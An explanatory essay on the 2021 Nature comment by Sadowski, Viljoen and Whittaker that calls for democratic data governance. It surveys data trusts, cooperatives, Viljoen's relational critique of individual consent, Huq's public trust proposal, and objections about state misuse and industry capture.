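# Sadowski, Viljoen and Whittaker's 2021 Nature comment on democratic data governance

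## The 2021 comment and the debate it entered

*Everyone should decide how their digital data are used — not just tech companies* is an opinion article, or "comment", that Jathan Sadowski, Salomé Viljoen and Meredith Whittaker published in *Nature* in July 2021 (volume 595, pages 169–171). Sadowski studies the political economy of digital technology, Viljoen is a legal scholar, and Whittaker is a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with AI's effects on society. The article is about data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect data about people, who holds the data and what anyone may do with them.

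The AI Now Institute carries the comment's two-sentence published summary under the date 1 July 2021. In it, Sadowski, Viljoen and Whittaker write that smartphones, sensors and consumer habits reveal much about society, and that "too few people have a say" in how these data are created and used. This is broader than the usual privacy complaint, which tends to start from what a company knows about one person. It concerns what data reveal about society, and it includes people's lack of say in whether the data should be created at all.

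Sadowski, Viljoen and Whittaker backed public data trusts as a remedy. These are bodies that public authority sets up to manage data for the public's benefit and that answer to the public. Sadowski cites the comment for this model in a passage he contributed to a 2022 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research institute. He adds that he sees such trusts as a beginning and not an endpoint.

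Policymakers already knew the phrase "data trust" when the comment appeared. Three weeks earlier, *The future of data trusts and the global race to dominate AI* (Artyushina, 2021) had called it a buzzword in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, where governments hoped that trusts would both counter surveillance by American platforms and boost their own AI industries. Much of the disagreement over data trusts arises because these two goals are not obviously compatible.

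### Consent, trusts and cooperatives

Most online services rely on each person's consent to use data about them, usually given by accepting a privacy policy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds rights to see, correct, delete and sometimes move that data. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, treats these rights as an extension of the consent model, since individuals still have to understand what a company is doing and object to it.

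A data trust hands that work to a trustee. *Data Trusts*, a paper by Element AI and Nesta that grew out of a 2018 workshop, explains the ordinary legal trust on which the idea is based. A settlor places an asset in the trust and writes down the trust's purpose and terms. The trustee then manages the asset for the beneficiaries, with duties of loyalty, prudence and diligence. If someone alleges harm, the trustee must show that they acted in the beneficiaries' best interests. In a data trust, the asset is data or legal rights over data. Patients might place their medical records in a trust set up to support research on their illness, and the trustee would decide which laboratories get a licence and on what conditions.

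In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how to use it. One of Duncan's examples is Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned by gig workers that helps ride-hailing and delivery drivers work out from their own data when and where it pays to drive. Duncan considers it a drawback that cooperatives have to survive in a market, sometimes against firms that pay workers less and use data more freely. Trusts and cooperatives are both data intermediaries, meaning bodies that stand between people and those who want data about them.

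All of these arrangements are hard to apply to training data, the text, images, records or human feedback from which developers build an AI model. A trustee can remove a record from a database, but removing what a model has already learned from it is much harder. Participants in the 2018 workshop anticipated this problem when they asked whether removing a person's data would be any real reparation once a company had trained a model on that data.

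### Proposals before 2021

The British government did much to popularise data trusts. A 2017 review it commissioned from Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended them as a fair and safe way to share data that would help the country's AI sector grow. The review did not settle what a data trust was. In July 2018 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, listed five meanings in use, including a legal structure, a mutual organisation and a store of data. The institute later defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent third-party stewardship of ...".

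Element AI, a company that sold AI products, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, held their workshop on 4 and 5 December 2018. Viljoen took part as a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. So did the law professor Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whose proposal figured in much of the discussion.

Element AI and Nesta begin with the practical failings of consent. Companies often do not know, or do not say, everything they will do with the data they collect. Users cannot negotiate the terms and often have no alternative provider. The paper cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of all the websites an average person visits in a year would take 244 hours, and that about 30 per cent of the policies of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms, require a postgraduate degree to understand.

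These are complaints about time and bargaining power, and a good trustee could plausibly help with both. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019) make roughly this case in *Bottom-up data Trusts*. People would pool the rights that laws such as the GDPR give them and delegate those rights to a trustee, who would owe them undivided loyalty and negotiate with companies for the whole group. There would be many trusts with different terms, so a cautious person could join a strict one, someone keen to support medical research could join a more generous one, and either could switch later. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collective governance, credits this design with giving a group a way to choose and to settle its conflicts, which a deal between one user and one platform cannot do.

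The scheme needs a fair amount of legal support. Delacroix and Lawrence want trusts to be simple to create, the data in them to be secure, and trustees to have the power to compel erasure and to move data elsewhere on the beneficiaries' behalf. But according to Duncan, EU law still prohibited people from delegating their data rights in 2023, so trustees could not readily obtain those powers.

Workshop participants also raised other difficulties. A trust with few members has little bargaining power, so participants suggested that governments could require companies in licensed trades, such as ride-hailing, to obtain personal data only through a trust. Choosing among trusts also takes effort, which brings back part of the burden that trusts are meant to remove. One proposed answer was "trusts of trusts", which would choose for people much as a mutual fund picks shares. Data that come from several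 parties at once are probably a harder problem. Nobody had a clear rule for what the trustee should do if one party wanted to withdraw and the others did not.

The most prominent attempt to build a data trust in these years came from Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It planned to redevelop part of Toronto's waterfront and proposed a "civic data trust" to govern the data it would gather in public spaces. Partners who wanted to install potentially invasive equipment, such as pedestrian counters, would have had to submit an impact assessment and get the trustees' approval. These terms were stricter on paper than any an ordinary website faces, but Sidewalk Labs had chosen them itself, and people would have consented to collection simply by walking into the area. Many at the workshop, where the company's general counsel gave a presentation, saw the project as a cautionary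 tale, and Sidewalk Labs later abandoned it.

Sean McDonald, another participant, argued in *Reclaiming data trusts* (2019) that large, well-financed interests that wanted as much data sharing as possible were shaping the public discussion of trusts. The history partly supports this. The British review aimed to make more data available for AI, an AI company co-hosted the workshop, and even Delacroix and Lawrence count easier access to large datasets among the benefits of their plan. This doesn't make trusts a bad idea, but enthusiasm for them was weak evidence of a wish to give the public control.

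Two proposals applied directly to the data that companies already hold. In a 2018 *Nature* article headlined "Use our personal data for the common good", Hetan Shah, then executive director of Britain's Royal Statistical Society, proposed limiting how long companies could control such data. In 2019 Andrea Nahles, then leader of Germany's Social Democrats, called for a "data for all" law, under which dominant digital companies would have to share anonymised data with others. Legislators could adopt either proposal without persuading millions of people to join anything, which is an advantage over the bottom-up trust.

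In 2020 Micheli and colleagues reviewed 173 academic and policy sources and, as Duncan recounts, found four emerging models: data sharing pools, data cooperatives, public data trusts and personal data sovereignty, in which individuals keep control of their own data. In a public data trust, a new or repurposed public body acts as the intermediary. Sadowski, Viljoen and Whittaker therefore favoured an institution that the literature had already named and described. In March 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) examined the legal forms available in Britain: trusts under UK trust law, cooperatives, and corporate or contractual arrangements. It found uses for all of them and treated the choice as dependent on the particular case.

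### What the three authors brought

Each of the three had reasons, worked out in their own writing, to want more than a better bargain for individual users.

Viljoen's reason, set out in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), is that data are a product of relations between people, so one person's choice about data affects others who never had a choice. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a later proposal for a trust over AI training data, illustrates her point with genetics: someone who shares their own genetic data also reveals something about the diseases their relatives may have. Bottom-up trusts do not obviously solve this problem. If anything, the trustee's strict duty of undivided loyalty to members makes it harder to weigh the interests of a relative who never joined.

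Sadowski came to the subject through economics. His article *The Internet of Landlords* (2020) places digital platforms within rentier capitalism, in which owners earn money by controlling something others need to use. He draws on it in his passage for the Ada Lovelace Institute, where he describes companies that insert themselves into every kind of interaction to extract data and control access, often capturing value without creating any. If he is right, a trustee who negotiates better terms with such a company is a little like a tenants' association that wins a lower rent from a landlord who still owns the building. His analysis is more persuasive about the trade in location data, which he mentions, than about a search engine or a map, where the company has built something people want.

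Whittaker was concerned about the power of technology companies over AI and over knowledge about it. She gave her fullest statement of this concern a few months after the comment, in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), when she was Minderoo Research Professor at New York University (Biometric Update, *Big Tech control over AI research*). She argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few large companies, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to work on modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which gain influence over what the public learns about AI and the business behind it. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters, and warns that critical researchers inside and outside universities are in a treacherous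 position.

Her history of the technology is open to challenge, since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a real change of technique in 2017. But it came out of Google and most benefited those who could train very large models on very large datasets, so the example does little to weaken her point about who holds the resources. Her point raises a more troublesome problem for data governance. If these companies' power rests on computing as well as data, public control of data would reach only one of its two sources. A public data trust that could refuse a company a dataset would still be unable to give a university the machines to use it.

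These arguments help explain why Sadowski, Viljoen and Whittaker would look to a public institution. A body that answers to the public can at least be told to consider people who never joined a voluntary association, and a legislature can give it powers over companies that no such association has.

The 2018 workshop had already found a problem with combining "public" and "trust", however. Suppose a city government is the trustee and voters then elect a new one with very different plans. In a traditional trust, the new government could not change the terms, because the settlor fixed them at the start and they bind the trustee. These fixed terms provide much of the protection a trust offers. If the terms could be revised, the arrangement would no longer be a trust in the traditional legal sense, and participants thought it would be closer to a company whose shareholders vote on changes. Anyone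 who wants a democratic data trust has to decide how much of that protection to give up. McDonald's civic trust is one compromise. Its trustees have to uphold a stated purpose, and people with an interest in the data help decide how to serve it.

It is also unclear whether public bodies could govern data effectively. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance by disability communities, notes that communities often rely on customary processes because data protection authorities lack resources. It also reports a worry that data trusts may reinforce existing inequalities of power.

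## Why individual consent is not enough

The objections to consent at the 2018 workshop were mostly practical: privacy policies are too long, and users cannot bargain. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that companies collect data about a person largely to learn about other people who resemble that person. Those other people are not party to the agreement, so improving it would do little for them, even if everyone read every policy and bargained as an equal. American privacy law mainly recognises harms to the person who supplied the data, such as collecting it without consent, obtaining consent by trickery, or exposing the person's identity.

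### Adam and Ben

Viljoen bases her main example on a real project. In July 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, were testing software that recognises tattoos. The FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of tattoos on prisoners and people under arrest. Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells police a tool for spotting tattoos that suggest gang membership. Officers photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in prison. Later, police use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

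In this version, a stronger right of consent would help. Adam had no real choice about the photograph. If the law let him refuse, he probably would, and then nobody could use his picture against Ben.

In Viljoen's next version of the example, TattooView AI buys TattooID, a social platform where enthusiasts post pictures of their tattoos. Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He willingly posts a picture of his tattoo and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView AI trains its tool on pictures like his, and police detain Ben. Nobody has deceived Adam or used his picture for a purpose he dislikes, but Ben, who consented to nothing, is in as much trouble as before.

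In Viljoen's terms, a *vertical data relation* is between a person and the body that collects their data, such as Adam and TattooView AI. A *horizontal data relation* is between people who share a feature, when someone uses data about some of them to act on others. Adam and Ben are in a horizontal relation because they share a tattoo, although they may never have met.

Adam belongs to what Viljoen calls Pcollect, the people from whom a company collects data about the feature, here everyone who has posted that tattoo. Ben belongs to Puse, the people on whom someone uses the data, here everyone whom police might pick out by the tattoo. The groups can overlap, since Ben may have posted a picture too. If ten thousand people have posted the tattoo and Adam deletes his picture, 9,999 remain and the tool works about as well. Ben has an interest in whether police may use such pictures to pick people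 out at all, whoever supplied them, and no single member of either group can decide that. Viljoen writes in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, "I cannot consent on behalf of another", yet in practice people do this all the time.

In Viljoen's account, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained about 87 million Facebook profiles, 70.6 million of them American, through an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" that 270,000 people downloaded. That is roughly 320 profiles for each person who installed the app. The extra profiles belonged to the installers' friends and family. The company used the information to train a program that aimed political advertisements at some of Facebook's 190 million American users, according to how likely each was to respond.

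Better consent rules would have fixed part of the Cambridge Analytica problem. If Facebook had needed each friend's permission before releasing that friend's profile, it would presumably have released far fewer than 87 million. But the company could still have trained a cruder program on the 270,000 people who agreed and used it to target everyone else. When Strickler raised the scandal in *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions*, Viljoen described the wrong as being drafted into a project one profoundly disagrees with, as a condition of living a digital life, and said she did not think consent was the issue.

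Other scholars have noticed the same spillover. Pałka (2020), in *Data Management Law for the 2020s*, starts by observing that each person's disclosure imposes costs on others, and Ben-Shahar, in *Why Fear Data*, calls treating privacy as the central problem of digital society a misdiagnosis. Economists would call Ben's detention an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the deal. Viljoen accepts this description but thinks it is incomplete. A factory owner would probably make the smoke disappear by magic if they could, but a company that sells predictions would not give up the ability to draw conclusions about Ben from Adam's data, because those conclusions are the product. That is also why companies press Adam so hard for his data.

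Viljoen adds a moral claim to this account of how the data business works. In her example, Alice installs an Amazon Ring, a doorbell with a camera, and joins an app that shares safety alerts with neighbours and the local police. Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, live nearby. Neither agreed to this, and both might benefit from having their porches watched, but Cara faces a greater risk that an alert will lead to violence against her. Viljoen concludes that data collection is unjust when it creates or deepens unequal relations between groups, even if everyone who supplied data did so freely. A reader could accept the earlier argument about Adam and Ben and still reject this conclusion, for instance by holding that the law should only compensate people for harm caused by others' data.

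Ari Waldman, a law professor, reviewed a 2020 draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars recommend work they like. He wrote that Viljoen "could not be more right" in her diagnosis. Between 2018 and 2020, legislators proposed nine comprehensive privacy laws in Congress and 42 in the states. Waldman thought most of them relied on individual rights and companies' internal compliance, and that neither would address the harm to people like Ben. He does not examine whether democratic institutions would do better.

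### Payment and stronger personal rights

One popular proposal is to pay people for their data. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner want a labour market in which people earn money for the data they produce, and Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, started a project to press Facebook and Google to pay users a "data dividend". The idea is appealing because these companies have grown rich from data they get for free.

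Viljoen doubts that payment would do much even for Adam. One person's data are worth almost nothing alone, so he would have little to bargain with. Privacy risks are also hard to price. People who tagged their friends in photographs in 2009 could not have known that companies would use the pictures for police facial recognition a decade later. The people who most need the money would also feel the most pressure to sell their data.

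Paying people for their data does not help Ben and may harm him. It gives Adam another reason to share his tattoo, and a lawful market in data makes it easier for police to buy data they might otherwise need a court's permission to demand. Viljoen gives the real example of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which bought access to phone location data from the company Venntel and used it to find and arrest people it suspected of being undocumented immigrants. ICE might have needed a warrant to get the same data from phone carriers or app companies.

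The rival reform treats personal data as an extension of the person and protects it with rights that nobody can sell. Viljoen associates this approach with the GDPR and with Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of "surveillance capitalism", and considers it stronger than payment. Adam could refuse collection, withdraw his consent later, or object when police used his own picture against him. But he could not stop them from using it against Ben, or from using someone else's picture. Viljoen calls it "arbitrary and nonsensical" to protect one man and exclude the other when both have the same interest in not being detained over a tattoo. Consent can also let companies resume practices that regulators had stopped. Facebook brought facial recognition back to Europe, despite an earlier ban, once users could opt in.

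Individual rights can do a little more for people like Ben than Viljoen's example implies, though still not much. When an officer runs a picture of Ben's arm through the tool, the police are handling data about Ben, so he has an ordinary vertical interest in it. Solove, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, lists a right not to be subject to automated decisions among those the GDPR grants, and that right belongs to the person the decision affects. The GDPR also places duties on companies whatever their users choose, and consent is only one of its six legal grounds for using data, as Viljoen acknowledges in a note. But Ben would have to find out that a tool had picked him out, and the officer could say that a human made the decision to detain him. Solove considers rights an important part of privacy law but thinks people ask far too much of them.

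### The water company and the water authority

Viljoen illustrates what democratic control would add by imagining two bodies that collect identical data. Watercorp, a company, records every use of water in each household, including filling a kettle, showering and brushing teeth. These records give a detailed picture of daily life. Watercorp could use them to help people save water, but it could also raise prices at busy times, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a town prone to drought, uses the same records to reduce consumption and plan how to share water fairly as supplies run down. The poorest districts are also the driest, so they have most to lose from a bad plan.

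An analysis based on consent has trouble distinguishing Watercorp from Waterorg. Under it, both schemes are acceptable if households agreed freely and could leave, and wrong otherwise. Asking whether households were paid has the same problem. Yet many people would object to Watercorp and accept Waterorg, and Viljoen thinks they would have good reason.

She tests this on Cate, a resident who fears that Waterorg will use the data against her. A right to opt out would not protect Cate, because Waterorg can infer the habits of a household like hers from similar households nearby. But if many people opt out, the plan gets worse for everyone, especially the poor districts. Cate therefore has to object to the whole scheme, and the town has to weigh her objection against the needs of people who depend on the scheme.

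Democratic control is meant to give people a say over why data are collected and on what terms, whereas consent only lets each person choose whether to take part. Viljoen therefore accepts that Waterorg may compel Cate to supply her data, provided that its decisions properly represent everyone with an interest in them. Public trusts are among the institutions she proposes for representing those interests, and she cites her comment with Sadowski and Whittaker when she introduces them.

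The comparison is somewhat loaded, because Watercorp has mostly dubious purposes and Waterorg has a good one. A harder test would have a contract limit Watercorp to finding leaks while Waterorg passed its records to the police. The officers who detain Ben and the ICE agents who buy location data also work for public bodies. Viljoen can reply that public ownership is not her standard. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, she understands democracy as a condition in which people relate to one another as equals, and she uses ICE's purchases as an example of domination. This answers the objection, but it sets a demanding standard for what counts as democratic. An elected council could vote for a scheme that fails to meet it, and somebody would then need the power to overrule the council.

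### Limits on use and outvoted minorities

A simpler way to protect Ben may be for a legislature to forbid police to detain anyone because of a tattoo match, no matter who supplied the pictures. American law already contains limits of this kind. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts who may use credit reports and for which purposes, and the health privacy law HIPAA forbids some uses of medical information. Viljoen mentions both as narrow exceptions to a system that otherwise leaves people to protect themselves. But legislators could widen these exceptions without creating a data trust or any other new body.

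Discrimination law looks less promising, because Ben would probably have to show that the tattoo stood in for race, ethnicity or another protected characteristic. He might be able to do that if the gang's members share a background. The law would not help him if the tool was equally error-prone for everyone.

Limits on data can also backfire. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms, and Viljoen counts fourteen states that apply them to private employers. She cites a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr which suggests that employers are more likely to discriminate against young Black applicants where such laws exist. Without information about an individual's record, some employers apparently relied on assumptions about the group. Someone therefore has to check what a rule does across a whole population and be able to change it.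 But a competent regulator could do that, and it's not obvious that the regulator would need to be a new kind of democratic institution.

A legislature that limits how data can be used is also making a collective decision, and it can weigh Ben's interests against those of people who fear the gang. Viljoen's theory supports such limits at least as well as it supports data trusts. For Ben, a ban would probably be quicker and safer than a new institution. The case for new institutions seems better for water data, where a ban would defeat the purpose because the public wants the data collected and the argument is over how to use them.

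Neither approach removes the danger of being outvoted. In a town where most people fear gangs and few have the tattoo, a majority might choose to buy TattooView AI's product. Viljoen says that democratic governance must balance fair recognition with "special concern for certain minority interests", and she mentions constitutional limits on what a body like Waterorg may do to individuals. Her standard of equality gives Ben's group grounds for complaint, but she does not propose a veto, a voting rule or a court of appeal that they could use.

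MyData's *In this together* (2023), a paper that came out of discussions between four advocacy organisations, distinguishes express groups from automatic ones. People choose to join an express group, such as a trade union, whereas someone else sorts them into an automatic group. Ben's group is automatic. It has no meetings or officers, and its members may not know they belong to it, so it is hard to see who would represent them on the board of a trust.

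The paper also sets out two theories of group rights. Under the choice theory, a group's rights come from its members' rights, and decisions must consider minority views. Under the interest theory, the group has interests of its own, which can outweigh a member's. Viljoen's treatment of Cate is closer to the interest theory, since Cate's views are heard but she must supply her data even if the decision goes against her.

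### The place of individual rights

Viljoen still keeps some rights for individuals. She says people should be protected against anyone singling them out or re-identifying them from data meant to show general trends, and should have rights over unique biometric identifiers. A fingerprint would qualify, but a gang tattoo presumably would not, because it is meant to be shared by other members.

Viljoen also thinks personal dignity matters, but she considers a deal between one person and one company a poor way to protect it. In another of her examples, Amy is in the first three months of pregnancy and wants to keep this private. A company might learn of the pregnancy from her fertility app, or infer it with 95 per cent confidence from what she has in common with women known to be pregnant. A right over the app's records would address only the first route. A ban on collecting such data would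 do more to block the second, but it would frustrate other women who want to share the information because they find the app useful. Viljoen wants a rule for the whole category of data that takes both groups into account.

Viljoen argues that strong individual rights can also obstruct collective governance. Cate could use them to block the drought plan. Viljoen reports that many commentators in the European Union believed the proposed Data Governance Act would violate fundamental rights by letting people hand over control of their data to an institution. Duncan found a similar obstacle to data trusts.

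Kaminski (2022), in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*, defends individual rights while conceding that they are not sufficient. She argues that these rights reflect what many people understand privacy to be and may help American privacy laws survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. They are also part of governance, she argues, because a system that relies only on central rules, often set in advance, will run into predictable problems that individual rights can help resolve. This seems right about Waterorg. If the authority's records wrongly show that Cate's household wastes water, Cate is the person most likely to notice, and a right to see and correct the records is more useful to her than a vote on the board. MyData similarly holds that many collective arrangements are stronger when they build on individual protections.

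Waldman disagrees. In *Privacy's Rights Trap*, he argues that individual rights lead people to think of privacy as their own responsibility and that they displace the reforms that would constrain companies. He and Kaminski agree that rights alone are not enough, but they differ over whether passing a law full of rights makes further reform more or less likely, a political question that Viljoen's theory cannot settle.

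A survey of 1,041 adults in Flanders, Belgium, in January 2024 provides some evidence about how much people want personal control. In *Public Perceptions of Personal Data Spaces for Citizen-Centered Health Data Governance*, van Schyndel, van Noord and colleagues (2026) asked respondents about We Are, a proposed secure vault in which people would keep their health data and decide who could use them. Respondents rated it 2.51 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, not significantly above the midpoint of 2.5. The researchers had expected a clearly positive result.

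Despite the lukewarm rating, respondents valued control. They rated its importance at 4.16 out of 5, against 3.83 for knowing what their data would be used for. When asked to choose up to three reasons for using We Are, 38 per cent chose the promise that nobody could use their data without consent. Only 15 per cent chose the chance to help decide which organisations could have access to the vaults, the option closest to collective governance.

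The survey measures attitudes toward such control, not whether it works, and respondents were given only a short description of it. Because they had volunteered for a panel, they may differ from other people in Flanders in relevant ways, even though they were matched to the Flemish population on characteristics such as age and education. The survey also does not test whether a vault would protect someone like Ben, whose problem comes from the data in other people's vaults.

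One result from van Schyndel and colleagues does fit Viljoen's comparison of the two water bodies. Participants were less willing to share data with a private recipient than with a public one, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Varying the purpose of sharing, between personal and public benefit and between commercial and non-commercial use, changed their answers by less than 0.15 points.

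## Public control of company data since 2021

A few months after the comment appeared, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, published *The Public Trust in Data*, a detailed plan for bringing company data under public control. The plan starts from an old common-law doctrine under which a state holds resources such as navigable waters and oyster beds for the public, and courts can stop the state from giving them away. In 1892 the US Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to undo the Illinois legislature's transfer of Chicago's lakefront to a railway company. Huq wants cities and states to treat data about their residents similarly.

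### Huq's public trust

Under Huq's plan, a city passes a law declaring its residents the beneficial owners of certain data. The city holds legal title on their behalf, but the data stay on the companies' servers. Huq would start with location data from ride-hailing services, navigation apps and sensors in public places, and later add data from home devices such as Amazon's Alexa, online shopping and social networks.

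Elected representatives would then decide what companies may do with the data. A company could keep making money from the data if it paid a fee or a share of its profits, which the trust would have to spend for residents' benefit. The city could forbid some uses, such as training facial recognition tools on pictures of people in the street. It could also set conditions for access. A traffic app might have to show that its recommendations kept congestion and pollution down, and a location service might have to help health authorities find disease outbreaks. Companies would give up money and a good deal of control, but they would hand over records only where a condition required it.

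A trustee, such as a public advocate or the state attorney general, would enforce the rules. The trustee could require a company to account for how it uses the data, take data back, seek fines and ask a court to stop a forbidden use. In extreme cases, the trustee could try to have the company dissolved. Huq also suggests letting private individuals challenge a licence in court, so that enforcement would not depend entirely on one official.

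This partly solves the problem raised at the 2018 workshop about combining "public" with "trust". A newly elected council could change the list of permitted uses, but courts could still strike down a deal that served a few companies at residents' expense. The council could presumably repeal the whole scheme, unless the state's constitution protected it.

The plan would do more than consent to protect Ben, whom police detained over a tattoo. A city could forbid companies to train recognition tools on any resident's pictures, regardless of what Adam had agreed to. But TattooView AI could still train its tool on pictures from other cities and sell it to Ben's police force. Huq expects that places as large as New York, Chicago and Los Angeles could set terms that companies would have little choice but to accept. That is plausible for a ride-hailing company, which needs the city's permission to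 operate, but the city would have much less leverage over a social network, which needs no such permission.

New York City's rule for ride-hailing companies, the best American example, fits this pattern. Since January 2019, the city has required these companies to disclose the time, place, route and fare of every trip, and the driver's pay, as a condition of operating. It uses the data to study traffic and to enforce a minimum wage for drivers. Washington, D.C., had obtained pick-up and drop-off data a year earlier, but only because Uber agreed to provide them. Huq counts New York's rule as a step towards a public trust, though the city does not own the data. The rule also gives the city the records, which his own design is meant to avoid.

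### A five-year limit

In his signed passages in the Ada Lovelace Institute report, Pavel's *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power* (2022), Sadowski instead considers limiting how long companies have exclusive control of data. Under one option, data that large companies collect would enter the public domain after a reasonable number of years. Another, taken from Shah's 2018 article, would let companies use data for perhaps five years before passing it to a national charitable corporation, which would give certified researchers access.

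Suppose a ride-hailing company records every passenger journey in 2026. Until 2031, only the company uses these records, to set prices and decide where to send drivers. In 2031 the records pass to a public body, and the 2027 records follow in 2032. A researcher could then check whether passengers in poor districts waited longer in 2026, and the city could see which journeys people made by car because there was no night bus.

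One of the passengers, Dana, travelled from her home to a cancer clinic every Tuesday. Even if her name were deleted from the records, anyone who knew her street could probably identify her. Sadowski says such schemes must keep individuals' data out of the public domain, which is a strong argument against the first option. The public body could instead keep the records on its own computers, admit only approved researchers, and publish only totals large enough to conceal any one passenger. Pavel describes another arrangement, in which the company keeps the records and answers approved queries, such as how many trips ended near a hospital. This creates fewer copies of Dana's travel records, but the public has to trust the company to answer accurately.

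Sadowski also concedes that competitors may see no benefit in "old" data. A rival could hardly use demand in 2026 to decide where to send drivers in 2031. Transport planners would get more from the records, since homes, hospitals and main roads mostly stay where they are. A regulator might find evidence that the company had overcharged some passengers, but only five years later. The limit therefore seems more useful for research than for promoting competition or stopping harm as it happens.

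The company might also delete the 2026 records in 2030 to avoid handing them over. The law could forbid this, but then it would force companies to keep personal data they might otherwise erase. That would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, under which organisations should not store personal data longer than they need them.

In the United States, the company might be able to claim compensation, because the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's confidential test results as property. Monsanto could seek payment if the government disclosed results it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had submitted them after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. By analogy, a five-year limit would be safer from such a claim if legislators passed it before a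 company collected the records. The analogy is imperfect because Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell pesticides. A ride-hailing company that needs a city licence is in a similar position, but many companies are not.

Huq would probably reply that the company has no property in the data to take. He argues that residents create the data's value and so have a collective title to it, much as John Locke thought people come to own what they mix their labour with. A judge could accept that residents contributed something and still find that the company also owns the data, because it built the service and organised the records.

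### Small cooperatives and large platforms

Sadowski thinks a system of many data cooperatives and similar bodies would, in principle, be more democratic than the present one. But he objects that they need political, economic and technical support that does not yet exist. Large companies control the market and the money, so he expects new cooperatives to fail or be bought by the companies they were meant to replace, unless those companies allow them to survive.

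Sadowski is also sceptical of laws that would make companies such as Facebook act as loyal caretakers of their users' data. He cites David Pozen and Lina Khan, who argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that such a duty would not seriously threaten Facebook's business model. Sadowski adds that the duty might even entrench the company's position.

He also thinks giving competitors access to the data isn't enough, since they could build profitable products of their own. He wants the public to help decide "how data is made, what it means, and why it is used". The public would have this say over transport services, energy utilities and credit rating agencies as well as the big platforms, and could decide to discard data altogether.

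Sadowski therefore wants governments to act first, by restricting companies' control over data and devices and by building their own data expertise with money they now spend on outsourcing services to technology companies. Public data trusts could then give smaller bodies computing infrastructure, expert managers, funding and legal protection. On this view, public trusts and cooperatives complement each other, and it matters a great deal which is set up first.

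His pessimism is most convincing about cooperatives that have to compete with a platform for customers. It applies less to UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health information about 500,000 volunteers. Van der Sloot and Keymolen's *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?* treats UK Biobank as an early example of a data trust. But UK Biobank has had public and charitable funding, so it also supports his point about resources.

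There are few figures on how data trust pilots have performed. Between August and October 2021, a survey commissioned by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body, covered 45 people who were running or studying data trusts and similar projects. According to GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, projects typically reported performing four or five of the six functions that GPAI expects of a data trust. They found the independent trustee's role especially hard to put into practice. This gap is serious because the trustee distinguishes a trust from an ordinary shared database.

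Respondents were generally optimistic about data trusts, but most people are optimistic about what they build or study. Neil Lawrence, one of the two scholars behind the bottom-up trust, also co-led the project. The survey counts what projects said they did, so it does not show that their members got better terms or suffered less harm. The three projects GPAI examined in more depth, Driver's Seat, Open Humans and MIDATA, were all bottom-up, so they are a poor guide to how a public trust would perform.

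### Misuse, capture and low participation

The most obvious objection to public control is that the state may abuse it. Immigration officers who already buy location data would presumably welcome getting it free from a city trust. Huq replies that his proposed trust would give officials no new access, because the data would remain with companies, and that the government already holds sensitive tax and social security records. He would also limit disclosure with rules like those that bind tax authorities.

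This reply is weaker than it looks, because Huq also suggests that a local trustee might have exclusive access to the data, and the trustee is a state official. If that official is the attorney general, the person who guards residents' location records may also be responsible for prosecuting some of those residents. A public advocate with no role in law enforcement would be a safer choice, and the law would have to keep the records from the police and other departments.

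Industry could also capture a data trust. Van der Sloot and Keymolen point out that data trusts may lead to more data processing than now, which gives companies a reason to seek influence over their boards or to promote the trusts they like. They note that Sidewalk Labs in Toronto raised the same fear. Pavel also sees a high risk of capture as long as large companies keep their present power.

Huq argues in defence that courts have used the public trust doctrine to deal with captured legislatures since the Chicago case. Some state courts examine closely why a government has licensed or sold a public resource. California's Supreme Court, for instance, told the state's water board to consider how diverting water to Los Angeles affected Mono Lake. Courts can probably recognise a giveaway as plain as the Chicago lakefront. They would find it harder to judge whether a fee for location data is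 too low, or whether a long series of individually reasonable licences has given a company most of what it wanted.

The fees also give a city a reason to want more data collected, because it earns money whenever companies use residents' data. The city could come to depend on that income even if no company ever influenced a board member.

Van der Sloot and Keymolen ask whether people should want data trusts at all, and say the answer may well be no. Gathering data in one place creates a tempting target for hackers. A trust with many members cannot negotiate separately for each of them, so it must sort them into groups whose profiles will fit some members badly. And if a trust releases only aggregated data, that data may fall outside the GDPR, leaving members unable to use their individual rights.

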